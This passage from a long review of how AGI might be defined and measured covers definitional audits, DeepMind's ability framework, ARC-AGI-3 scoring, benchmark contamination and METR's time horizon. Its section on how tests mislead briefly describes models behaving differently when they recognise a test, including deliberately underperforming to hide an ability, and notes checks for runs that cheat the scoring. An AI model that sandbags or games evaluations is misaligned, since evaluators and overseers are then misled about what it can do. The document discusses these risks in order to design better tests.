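| Comparison | Partial: names human workers but not their skill or cost | High: names the well-educated adult |
| Stability | Partial: has no procedure for updating the occupations | Partial: fixes the domains but not the weights or the adapted tests |

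According to the audit, OpenAI wrote the Charter and has a financial interest in either verdict. Announcing AGI could help the company raise funds, while denying it could help the company avoid regulation. The Charter names nobody to certify the result and offers no appeal. Hendrycks and colleagues come from many institutions, and Aguilera Briones found no documented financial interest in a verdict, but they ran the tests themselves and no outside body has a formal role. Aguilera Briones adds that they do not control the underlying psychological theory. However, Kevin McGrew is one of them, and the paper repeatedly cites his work on that theory.

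OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft shows why the audit is worth doing. According to Aguilera Briones, the companies' 2019 terms left OpenAI to decide whether it had reached AGI, which would affect Microsoft's rights. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration. In April 2026 they changed the terms again so that the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones.

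Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other raters would agree. Some might not, because two of the three "high" grades for the ten-ability definition look generous. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their tests vary in precision and that different graders could arrive at different totals, which suggests only partial testability. The comparison with a "well-educated adult" is also less exact than it sounds if a perfect score requires mastery that many such adults lack. The framework is most useful as a list of questions, which evaluators can use to find what a definition leaves open without accepting anyone's grades.

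### The argument that language models already qualify

Aguilera Briones applied the framework to the common claim that language models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. A performance definition could support this claim if the tasks were broad enough. The ten-ability definition also compares models with a well-educated adult, but requires them to match that adult on all ten abilities, and evidence from 2024 and 2025 showed that they did not. The disagreement was partly about which definition to apply, so newer models could do better on the ten abilities without resolving it.

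Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make the most careful version of the claim in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. They assume that people have general intelligence, and set aside views like Gopnik's, that nobody has it, as too far removed from most discussion of AI.

According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they then test for general intelligence by looking for strong performance across a broad range of domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They do not require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like brain or superhuman ability, since no individual person has all of these. This is a reasonable correction to Begoli and Sadovnik's standard of "any intellectual task a human can", which no single human could meet.

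Readers of *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, challenged this step. Chen and colleagues start from the idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later say that requiring a body is human-centred bias. Daniel Story objected that their own starting point was human-centred, and that some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body. Chen and colleagues could answer by excluding physical tasks from the start, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. That would make their argument consistent but narrow its claim.

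The next premise is that we should judge machines by their behaviour, as we judge each other, since we do not look inside people's heads to check that they understand. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied that a large enough look-up table, with a stored answer to every possible question, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. He argued that we rightly trust a person's answers more because we know they come from a brain like our own. If people had spent years making imitation fruit, a quick look would no longer be enough to tell us that an apple in the grocer's was real.

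Maudlin is right that good answers do not by definition prove intelligence. But his standard would be hard to use because, as he admits, we do not understand how people produce their answers either. Testers face a smaller version of his problem when models have memorised test questions, and using new questions helps to detect this.

Chen and colleagues describe three tiers of evidence, in increasing order of difficulty. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. Johnson mentions a March 2025 study in which judges in a Turing test took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The second, expert tier includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. Chen and colleagues think leading models have reached the first two tiers. The third is revolutionary scientific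 discovery, which is more than we ask of ordinary people.

This evidence comes largely from the abilities language models are best at. GPT-5 scored 29 of 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of 70 for everything else. Such a system can be expert at mathematics but unable to remember the previous day. David Duffy, another reader at Daily Nous, compared language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that damages memory, and did not think such deficits would stop anyone from being generally intelligent. His comparison is a serious problem for any definition under which a zero on one ability rules out general intelligence, but it is less useful for judging whether a system could hold down a job.

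Finally, Chen and colleagues argue that the other things language models lack are not part of intelligence:

- *Goals of their own.* They compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Will Conner replied that general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them adaptively, and that the comparison does not show otherwise.
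- *Efficient learning.* A chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed a single year. Elisa Freschi answered that children learn language from so little data that they must be recognising patterns in a way that the models do not. On Chollet's definition the chess example fails outright, because speed of learning is the thing he wants to measure.
- *Reliable facts.* People have false memories too, and assert them confidently. But as another reader pointed out, a philosophy professor can usually tell you roughly where her knowledge runs out, and a model's errors are much harder to predict.

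Anyone who defines AGI by performance and judges it by behaviour has good reason to accept the conclusion, but the argument is much less useful for checking a particular system. Chen and colleagues hold that any exact threshold is arbitrary and that we recognise clear cases without one. An evaluator using that standard can reject a pocket calculator, but has no rule for judging a model that is excellent at mathematics and has no lasting memory.

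### Is AGI the wrong target?

The question of whether AI has human-level intelligence may be poorly posed. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to Chen and colleagues, describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. The post adds that the history of intelligence testing shows how tempting it is to treat intelligence as one thing, and how much confusion follows.

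Aguilera Briones reports a related objection that people choose definitions of AGI that reflect their values. Someone who cares about jobs will look at how many workers a system replaces, while someone who admires quick learning will look at how fast it learns. Better tests cannot settle which abilities are worth counting or building, so the argument over AGI could continue however much evidence there is. Aguilera Briones places OpenAI's chief executive close to this view because he has publicly questioned whether the term is useful, while his company raises money on the promise of building AGI.

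A government that waited for AGI before acting could also miss other kinds of AI that arrive first. Hendrycks and colleagues list several that could come before or after AGI, including systems that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, attack critical infrastructure, or carry out all of AI research without people. Aguilera Briones points out that research on preventing harmful behaviour does not need the AGI label either.

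These are good reasons to stop treating AGI as the one event that matters. Measurement is still useful, because researchers can track a profile of abilities without setting a threshold for AGI. Burnell and colleagues propose reporting this kind of profile, with each ability compared to human results. If a new model's score for storing memories goes from 0 to 6, that is worth knowing under any definition of AGI. Officials can set separate limits for particular dangers.

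The profile still depends on someone's choice of abilities, and it does not give the yes-or-no answer needed to apply a contract or law that mentions AGI. Aguilera Briones points out that definitions can also be used for forecasting or early warning of risk, and that more false alarms should be acceptable in a warning than in a public verdict. A single definition is unlikely to serve all these purposes well.

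People who must decide whether a system is AGI should set the criteria before seeing its results. For example, they could require it to score above the median of a representative sample of adults with an upper secondary education on each of ten abilities. They would also have to specify which tools the system may use, whether it must set its own goals, and which third-party evaluator decides whether it meets the criteria. Other people could reasonably choose a different sample or a higher score, but a system could clearly fail this definition, and its developer could not change the criteria afterwards.

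### Consciousness

Begoli and Sadovnik wanted researchers to settle how general intelligence relates to consciousness, which roughly means having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. Most testable definitions leave consciousness out. Hendrycks and colleagues don't include it in their list of ten abilities, and Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it can accomplish, regardless of what goes on inside it.

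A definition of AGI could require consciousness, on the grounds that a machine without any experience only imitates thought. Evaluators could then declare AGI only if they had an accepted test for consciousness, and the indicators researchers have proposed are still disputed. A machine might do the work of every scientist and civil servant in a country and not count as AGI, so any safeguards that depended on the label would not apply to it.

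Leaving consciousness out makes the definition testable, but a finding that a system is AGI would then not show whether it can suffer or should have rights. Many people think that mice are conscious, even though mice are far less intelligent than humans. A machine could likewise be conscious long before it met any definition of AGI, so researchers should investigate consciousness separately, without waiting for a verdict on AGI.

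## Building tests of general intelligence

If researchers agree to call a system AGI when it beats the median adult on each of ten abilities, they still need questions for each ability, people to answer them, and a way to score the answers. Google DeepMind's framework is a plan for producing all three, while the ARC-AGI-3 games are a finished test of one ability, learning in unfamiliar surroundings.

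### Google DeepMind's framework

Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into eight basic faculties and two composite ones, problem solving and social cognition, which use several of the others at once.

| Faculty | Example of what it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Counting the objects in a picture |
| Generation | Speaking with the right stress and intonation |
| Attention | Ignoring irrelevant information |
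| Learning | Picking up a skill by watching someone else |
| Memory | Remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop |
| Reasoning | Drawing a valid conclusion from a set of facts |
| Metacognition | Monitoring one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, and switching to a new approach |
| Problem solving | Solving problems in a particular field |
| Social cognition | Responding appropriately to other people |

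This list overlaps with the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues, but a system could do well on one list and badly on the other. For example, Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately from their ten faculties, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

Some machine abilities have no exact human equivalent. For example, people read with their eyes, whereas a language model receives text already split into chunks. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person reading it on a page. They also expect future systems to have abilities that their list leaves out.

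The protocol has three stages. In the first, evaluators give the system many private tasks for each faculty. They vary the difficulty and the format, since a system may be good at multiple-choice questions but bad at open-ended ones. Each task should isolate one faculty as far as possible. For example, if a system can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory.

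Evaluators then collect a human baseline on the same tasks, under the same conditions, and work out what percentage of the people the system beats on each faculty. They could average its results on the tasks, but Burnell and colleagues think item-response theory might be more informative. This statistical method estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, so evaluators can compare people who answered different questions.

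The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty. A system below the median in any faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks, while one above the median in all ten would probably cope with many. Even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten would need further checks, because no practical sample of people includes the full range of human ability.

Most adults would fail a test that required them to beat the median on all ten abilities, even though people might describe the test as "matching the median adult". If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be in the top half on every one. They are related, but even if every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed the usual bell curve, the share would be only one in eleven.

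### What the Kaggle competition produced

Google DeepMind asked outsiders to build tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to build a test and try it on leading models.

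Turn Bench won a prize for executive functions, and one of its two creators describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. The benchmark has two sets of simple games. In one set, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The target changes partway through. Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, but then that it must finish what it had started, and it carried on building.

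In the battle games, each side has three creatures with hidden strengths against one another. The model Qwen3-30B found an ideal match-up on its third turn but went back to check the worse ones until about turn 13. The game then reversed the strengths, and the model did not explore again. Since these games require little knowledge or arithmetic, failures like this are reasonable evidence of poor planning or inflexibility.

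Five people tried the Turn Bench games and found them trivial, but that is too few to show how most adults would do. The benchmark's creator also admits that it does not closely resemble real work and has not shown stable results when the prompt changes.

The creator also proposed measuring a model's confidence through bets instead of asking for a percentage. Suppose a model wins $1 for a right answer, loses $3 for a wrong one and gets nothing for declining. It gains money on average by answering only if its answer is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. A model that claims to be 60 per cent sure and still answers is either misreporting its confidence or failing to act on it.

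*Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry on metacognition, tested seven models on 100 questions in three separate runs. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.58 and the worst 0.30. Such scores can rank models, but evaluators would need human results on the same questions to tell whether 0.58 is a weakness.

The judging also drew criticism, with critics calling one of the top winners "blatant AI slop", according to nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. A test written with AI help could still be good, but winning a prize does not replace the independent audit in Burnell and colleagues' protocol.

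### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning led to a test on a much larger scale, ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, set up a small game studio to make it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's account of the test, describes games that avoid words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas that nearly everyone has, for example that objects persist, fall and bounce.

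The system sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. It learns from the prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but it has to find out by experiment what the keys do and what counts as winning. The first level is easy, and later levels require the system to combine what it has learned.

ARC-AGI-3 counts every action that affects the game, including exploratory ones, but doesn't count thinking or the model's internal tool use. It therefore measures how much experience a system needs. A model could deliberate for an hour over each move without lowering its score, so the foundation reports the cost of a run alongside the score.

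For the human baseline, ten members of the public tried each game at a centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of players did.

If the baseline is h actions and the system takes a, its score for the level is

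S = min(1.15, h ÷ a)²

Squaring increases the penalty for inefficiency. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Evaluators stop a run at five times the baseline, when the system could earn at most 4 per cent for the level. The limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. The paper gives the maximum level score as 115 per cent, but its formula squares the limit, which allows 132 per cent.

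Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, which add up to 15. Here is an imaginary system's result:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | System's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 25 | 50 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0% |

Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15, or about 37 per cent. The game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10 ÷ 15, or 67 per cent. The final result is the average score across all games.

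There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models over the internet, where the games could leak. The foundation guards the other half more closely and uses them for its competition. *Schema* (2026) reports results on the public games, which contain 183 levels, because the private ones are not available for general academic use. The foundation does not accept public scores as evidence of progress towards AGI. To show why, it released a program that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves.

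When the test came out in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model on the private games was 0.50 per cent. GPT-6 Astra has since scored far higher, though its score depended heavily on its harness, the software around the model during the test.

### The theoretical ideal

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 had to choose which games to include, and a different choice might have favoured other systems. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoided the choice in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) by including every environment that a computer could simulate. Their measure is

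Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which may be a person, an animal or a machine. Each μ is an environment in which the agent acts, observes what happens and receives rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The sum (Σ) runs over all the environments, so an agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is its average success across them, weighted towards the simpler ones.

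The weights fall quickly as programs get longer. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, one with a 5-bit program has 1/32, and one with a 10-bit program has 1/1,024. An agent that succeeds only in the 3-bit environment scores 0.125. An agent that fails there but succeeds in the other two scores about 0.032, although most people would probably call it more intelligent.

Legg and Hutter justified the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. The situations that matter to people may not be mostly the ones with short programs. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier and shorter version of the proposal, Legg and Hutter conceded that it had "a few weaknesses".

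Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, you would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify which. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Program length depends on the programming language, so two evaluators using different languages could rank the same agents differently.

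In 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a practical version called the "anytime" test. It replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a related quantity that can be calculated because it also counts a program's running time. The agent starts with a short session in a simple environment. If it does well, it gets a more complex environment and more time, and if it does badly, it gets a simpler one. The environments are balanced so that random actions earn nothing on average. Evaluators can stop at any time and use the current estimate, which improves as the test goes on. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011), from the same project, aimed to measure apes, people and machines this way.

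*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) takes another practical approach, estimating Υ from a sample of programs. The anytime test can also be run in practice, but after researchers tried a prototype on people and AI algorithms, *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) concluded that it did not measure intelligence properly. Universal intelligence is more useful as a standard for criticising tests than as a test itself, because it prompts evaluators to consider which environments they have left out and how they have weighted the rest.

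### How tests mislead

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. The ARC Prize Foundation found signs of it in Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Chollet's earlier puzzles represent colours by numbers, and the foundation's prompt contained only the numbers, without naming the test or saying which colours they represented. The model still correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. Its training data presumably included a lot of ARC material.

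This does not prove that Gemini had memorised any answers. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions, so that even new private puzzles closely resemble ones the model has trained on. Keeping the questions secret does not prevent this. The foundation addresses the problem by making the private games different in kind from the public ones.

A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it can no longer separate them. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, according to the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Language models drafted the report, and researchers then checked and revised it. Chollet's first set of puzzles lasted longer. The winning entry solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles in 2020, and ARC Prize (2024) reported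 a best result of 55.5 per cent four years later.

Sarma and colleagues recommend adding new questions every month or generating them during the test. Evaluators can also score more strictly. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 easy questions about text and pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) presented it as a test of reliability. One question asks for the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single attempt. The questions come in families of four variants, and the average for those five models fell to 85.6 per cent when a model had to get all four right across repeated attempts.

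Occasional random errors would explain most of that drop. A model with a 97 per cent chance of answering each question correctly has an 89 per cent chance of getting four in a row right, and slightly less than a 50 per cent chance of getting 23 in a row right. A model can therefore score nearly perfectly on single attempts and still be unsuited to long tasks.

A test has weak construct validity if it measures something other than the ability it is meant to measure. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test reasoning, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines performance on it. A person sees a picture, while a model may receive thousands of numbers and have to work out where the shapes are. The foundation had rejected this explanation because one model solved a game almost perfectly once it had a suitable harness. This is weaker evidence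 than it seems, because the harness let the model run its own programs on past frames, which could have helped it to perceive as well as to plan.

A better check would give the same games to the same model as numbers, as pictures and as a written list of objects. If the score rises sharply with the list, perception was the problem. Evaluators should also look at how test developers chose the questions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the whole ARC series as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and the public contest that accompanies Humanity's First Exam asks for everyday questions that models get wrong. Such questions are useful for finding weaknesses, but a test made up only of them would underestimate machines, just as a test of long multiplication would underestimate people.

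Poorly described human baselines can mislead even when the data are good. The foundation reports that humans can solve 100 per cent of the ARC-AGI-3 games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. Many games had six or more successful players, but the typical person would not finish every game. The baseline also leaves out people who failed a level, whereas a system that fails gets zero. A system that equals the baseline has therefore matched the median successful player, and may well have beaten the median participant. Evaluators should report how many people tried each task, how many failed or gave up, how they were recruited and paid, and whose results were excluded.

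Changing the harness can affect a score more than changing the model. On a variant of one public ARC-AGI-3 game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University. On another game it scored 0.0 per cent with or without the harness. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that scores from special harnesses mostly reflect the ingenuity of the people who make the harnesses, so it bases its official scores on a plain prompt with no added tools.

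Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They accept that this can resemble calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. The two approaches differ less in practice, because a company may run tools behind its own service where the foundation cannot see them. Evaluators can publish results with both a standard harness and the developer's own, and test both on tasks that the harness builders have never seen.

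The same pair of scores also shows how a test can understate a model's ability when testers make too little effort to draw it out. A tester who used only the plain prompt would have reported that Opus 4.6 could not play the game at all. Turn Bench's co-creator treats any benchmark score as ability multiplied by how well the test draws it out, and would like evaluators to try several prompts and report the range of results. Evaluators need to set the prompts and the amount of computing beforehand, because otherwise they could keep trying until they got a result they liked. A low score is much better evidence of inability if it follows a serious attempt rather than a single prompt.

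Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A model could be more careful than it would be with a customer, and so appear more reliable than it is, or it could deliberately do badly to hide an ability. Adding more questions of the same kind would not help, because the model could recognise those too. Evaluators can make test questions resemble ordinary requests, compare the results with records of ordinary use, and see whether the score changes when they remove clues that reveal the test. An unchanged score is reassuring, though the model may be using clues that nobody thought to remove.

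### Tests designed for people

In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs to take IQ tests, and the programs scored about as well as people. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) calls this the first empirical demonstration that such tests are not valid for machines.

IQ tests work on people because someone who is good at one kind of mental task tends to be good at others, so psychologists can test a few abilities and infer the rest. Decades of research also link people's test scores to success at school and work. But a program written to continue number series may be unable to do anything else.

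A test designed for humans could also be valid for machines, but researchers would have to show this separately. The most useful evidence would be that scores predict how well different models do on unfamiliar tasks that need the same ability. A planning test, for example, should be better than a vocabulary test at predicting which models can finish long projects. Otherwise, it may only show which models are newer and better at everything. Researchers could measure the ability to finish long projects with METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of task that models can complete.

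Scores should also stay about the same when researchers change details that are irrelevant to the ability, such as names, layout or answer format. If researchers deliberately impair a model's memory, its memory score should fall much further than its reasoning score. Little evidence of this kind exists so far. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish how each of their ten faculties relates to performance on real tasks.

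Identical test conditions can be unfair. *On the universality of cognitive tests* distinguishes the task, which must be the same for everyone, from the interface, which should suit each test-taker. A blind person can take a reasoning test in braille, and a language model can take one as text. This conflicts slightly with Burnell and colleagues' rule that people and machines should work under the same conditions. Evaluators could adapt the interface freely where it is unrelated to the ability being tested, but not, for instance, turn a picture into words in a test of vision.

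### A minimal battery

A first battery could follow the specification below. The numbers are illustrative, and no organisation has adopted them.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Domains | All ten of DeepMind's faculties, with at least three kinds of task for each. Learning includes unfamiliar games without instructions. |
| Hidden items | 200 private items per faculty, in 50 families of four variants. Published examples differ in kind from the private items. Evaluators retire every item that a developer's servers have received. |
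| Baseline group | 1,000 adults with at least an upper secondary education, representative of the population and paid partly by results. Those who fail or give up still count. |
| Repetitions | Five attempts at every item with each of three prompts fixed in advance. |
| Reporting | The full profile with margins of error, and every run, including failed ones. The report names the model version, harness, tools, prompts and cost. |

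For a single harness, this comes to 30,000 answers from the system. No person could answer all 2,000 items, so each person would answer 20 per faculty. That still gives about 100 human answers per item. Long games would need a separate arrangement. A third-party evaluator should hold the items and run the tests.

The average over repeated attempts shows how often the system succeeds, and the share of families in which it succeeds every time shows how far people can rely on it. Evaluators should score the human sample on comparable families, since people make careless mistakes too.

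With a sample of 1,000 people, a system that beats half of all adults would usually score between the 47th and 53rd percentiles, even if the tests were perfect. Such errors matter more when a system must pass in every domain. If a system that deserves to pass has a 95 per cent chance of doing so in each of ten domains, and the errors are independent, its chance of passing all ten is only about 60 per cent.

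Evaluators should allow three verdicts for each faculty: above the median, below it, or too close to call. When a result is too close to call, they should retest with new items, but they should fix the number of retests beforehand so that a developer cannot keep trying until its system passes by chance. They should also report what percentage of the baseline group scored above the median on all ten faculties, so that nobody mistakes this standard for the ability of an ordinary adult.

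## Tracking a gradual emergence with indicators and triggers

If AGI emerges gradually, there may be no event that everyone recognises as its arrival. Governments and companies can still prepare by tracking a few quantities, called *indicators*, and deciding in advance what they will do when one reaches a set value, called a *trigger*. If a town evacuates its lowest streets whenever the river reaches four metres, the river's height is the indicator and four metres is the trigger.

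### The fire alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, doubts that any sign of approaching AGI will be clear enough to make people act together. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) draws on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three did not respond, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, students responded 75 per cent of the time when alone and 10 per cent when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

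Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm removes that fear because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. It is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it makes leaving socially safe. He expects many signs of AGI but none that works like a fire alarm, because people will always be able to argue about what a sign means.

One of his reasons is that even the leading people in a field misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when the answer was fifty years, but he argues that the two situations felt the same to the people in them.

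Another reason is that an impressive result may only show that the task was easier than people thought, as Deep Blue did for chess. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive feat they were confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, one of them chose Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best systems at the time got 50 to 60 per cent right, and the researcher was confident that none would reach 80 or 90. Within months a new method reached about 70.

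The disputes of September 2026 fit this argument well, since people who had the same test results disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. The argument is weaker against a signal agreed on beforehand. One reader of the essay pointed out that we respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill us to, and suggested that a fairly arbitrary advance in AI could work as an alarm if people had trained to respond to it. Officials would then have to agree on what to do when an indicator reaches a certain level, which is easier than agreeing on whether that level means AGI.

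### Canaries

Miners once took canaries underground because the birds suffered from bad air before people noticed it. Cremer and Whittlestone (2020), in *Canaries in Technology Mines*, look for advances that could give a similar warning of human-level AI. They took the idea from the computer scientist Oren Etzioni and do not mention Yudkowsky, but their proposal answers part of his argument. People had suggested canaries before, and *What achievements have people claimed will be warning signs*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, mentions self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted a systematic way to choose them. Their method has three steps:

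1. *Find the milestones.* Researchers ask experts what current methods cannot do, and turn each limitation into a milestone. Experts know the limits of their own tools much better than they know the date of AGI.
2. *Map how they depend on each other.* A group of experts draws an arrow from one milestone to another if progress on the first would make progress on the second more likely.
3. *Pick the canaries.* These are the milestones with the most outgoing arrows, because progress on them could soon spread to many other abilities. In *Artificial Canaries* (2024), a fuller version that first appeared in 2021, Cremer and Whittlestone add bottlenecks, which are milestones that researchers cannot get around.

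In a trial, Cremer and Whittlestone compiled 34 milestones from interviews with 25 experts, including machine-learning researchers, psychologists and philosophers. They drew the map themselves, so they call the results preliminary. Two milestones had the most arrows. One was the ability to form abstract, symbol-like representations, which they thought would help with grammar, mathematics and memory. The other was flexible memory, the ability to store, retrieve and revise knowledge, which they thought would help a system keep learning and act when rewards are long delayed. The later version adds a third canary, the ability to reason about things that can't be seen, such as another person's intentions.

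Language models have since developed in a somewhat different order from the one on the map. On the ten-ability test, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories, yet it could complete software tasks that take a person two hours. This does not refute the map. An arrow only means that one advance makes another more likely, and a model can keep notes in its working memory. But anyone who waited for flexible memory before preparing for long tasks would have started too late.

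Cremer and Whittlestone suggest a low threshold for what counts as a canary, because they would rather have some false alarms than miss a real warning. They also admit that the method assumes some delay between the warning and the event, and that a good map of what AI lacks could help developers build it faster. With their method, people can decide in advance what to watch for, although it cannot supply Yudkowsky's undeniable sign.

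### METR's time horizon

The best-known indicator of AI progress is the time horizon, from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon may take much less than two hours to complete a task that takes a person two hours.

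METR first times people on each task. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, asks them to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. METR uses estimates where it has no reliable timings. The professionals start each task without knowing its context, so *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new employee could do in two hours, not someone who already knows the project.

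METR then gives the model six attempts at every task, about 1,000 runs in all, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, so that going from one hour to two counts the same as going from eight to sixteen. It can be written as

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

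where P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, P is one half. Take an imaginary model with a horizon of four hours and a b of 1. It succeeds at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks.

These are some of METR's readings:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
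|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR published time-horizon figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but did not consider them robust. It had also not found a stable growth rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but METR's January 2026 table gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are close to four months.

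METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, probably because too few of them are long enough that the best models fail. Suppose one model has a 16-hour horizon and another a 32-hour horizon, both with a b of 1. The first would succeed on 67 per cent of eight-hour tasks and the second on 80 per cent. If the test had only ten such tasks, the models' scores would differ by about one task, a gap that one faulty task could hide.

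Estimates of shorter time horizons can change too, so a trigger has to name the version of the test. One page of METR's website still gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which comes from the earlier set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set and found that the new values generally lay within the old margins of error. GPT-5's value still rose by more than half, as much as the trend would add in two and a half months if the horizon doubled every four months. In March 2026 METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had raised some recent values by up to a quarter.

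The time horizon also covers less than general intelligence. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark them. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when reviewers judged the work as a whole. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer. Progress there was also exponential, but the horizons differed in length, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

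### AI that does AI research

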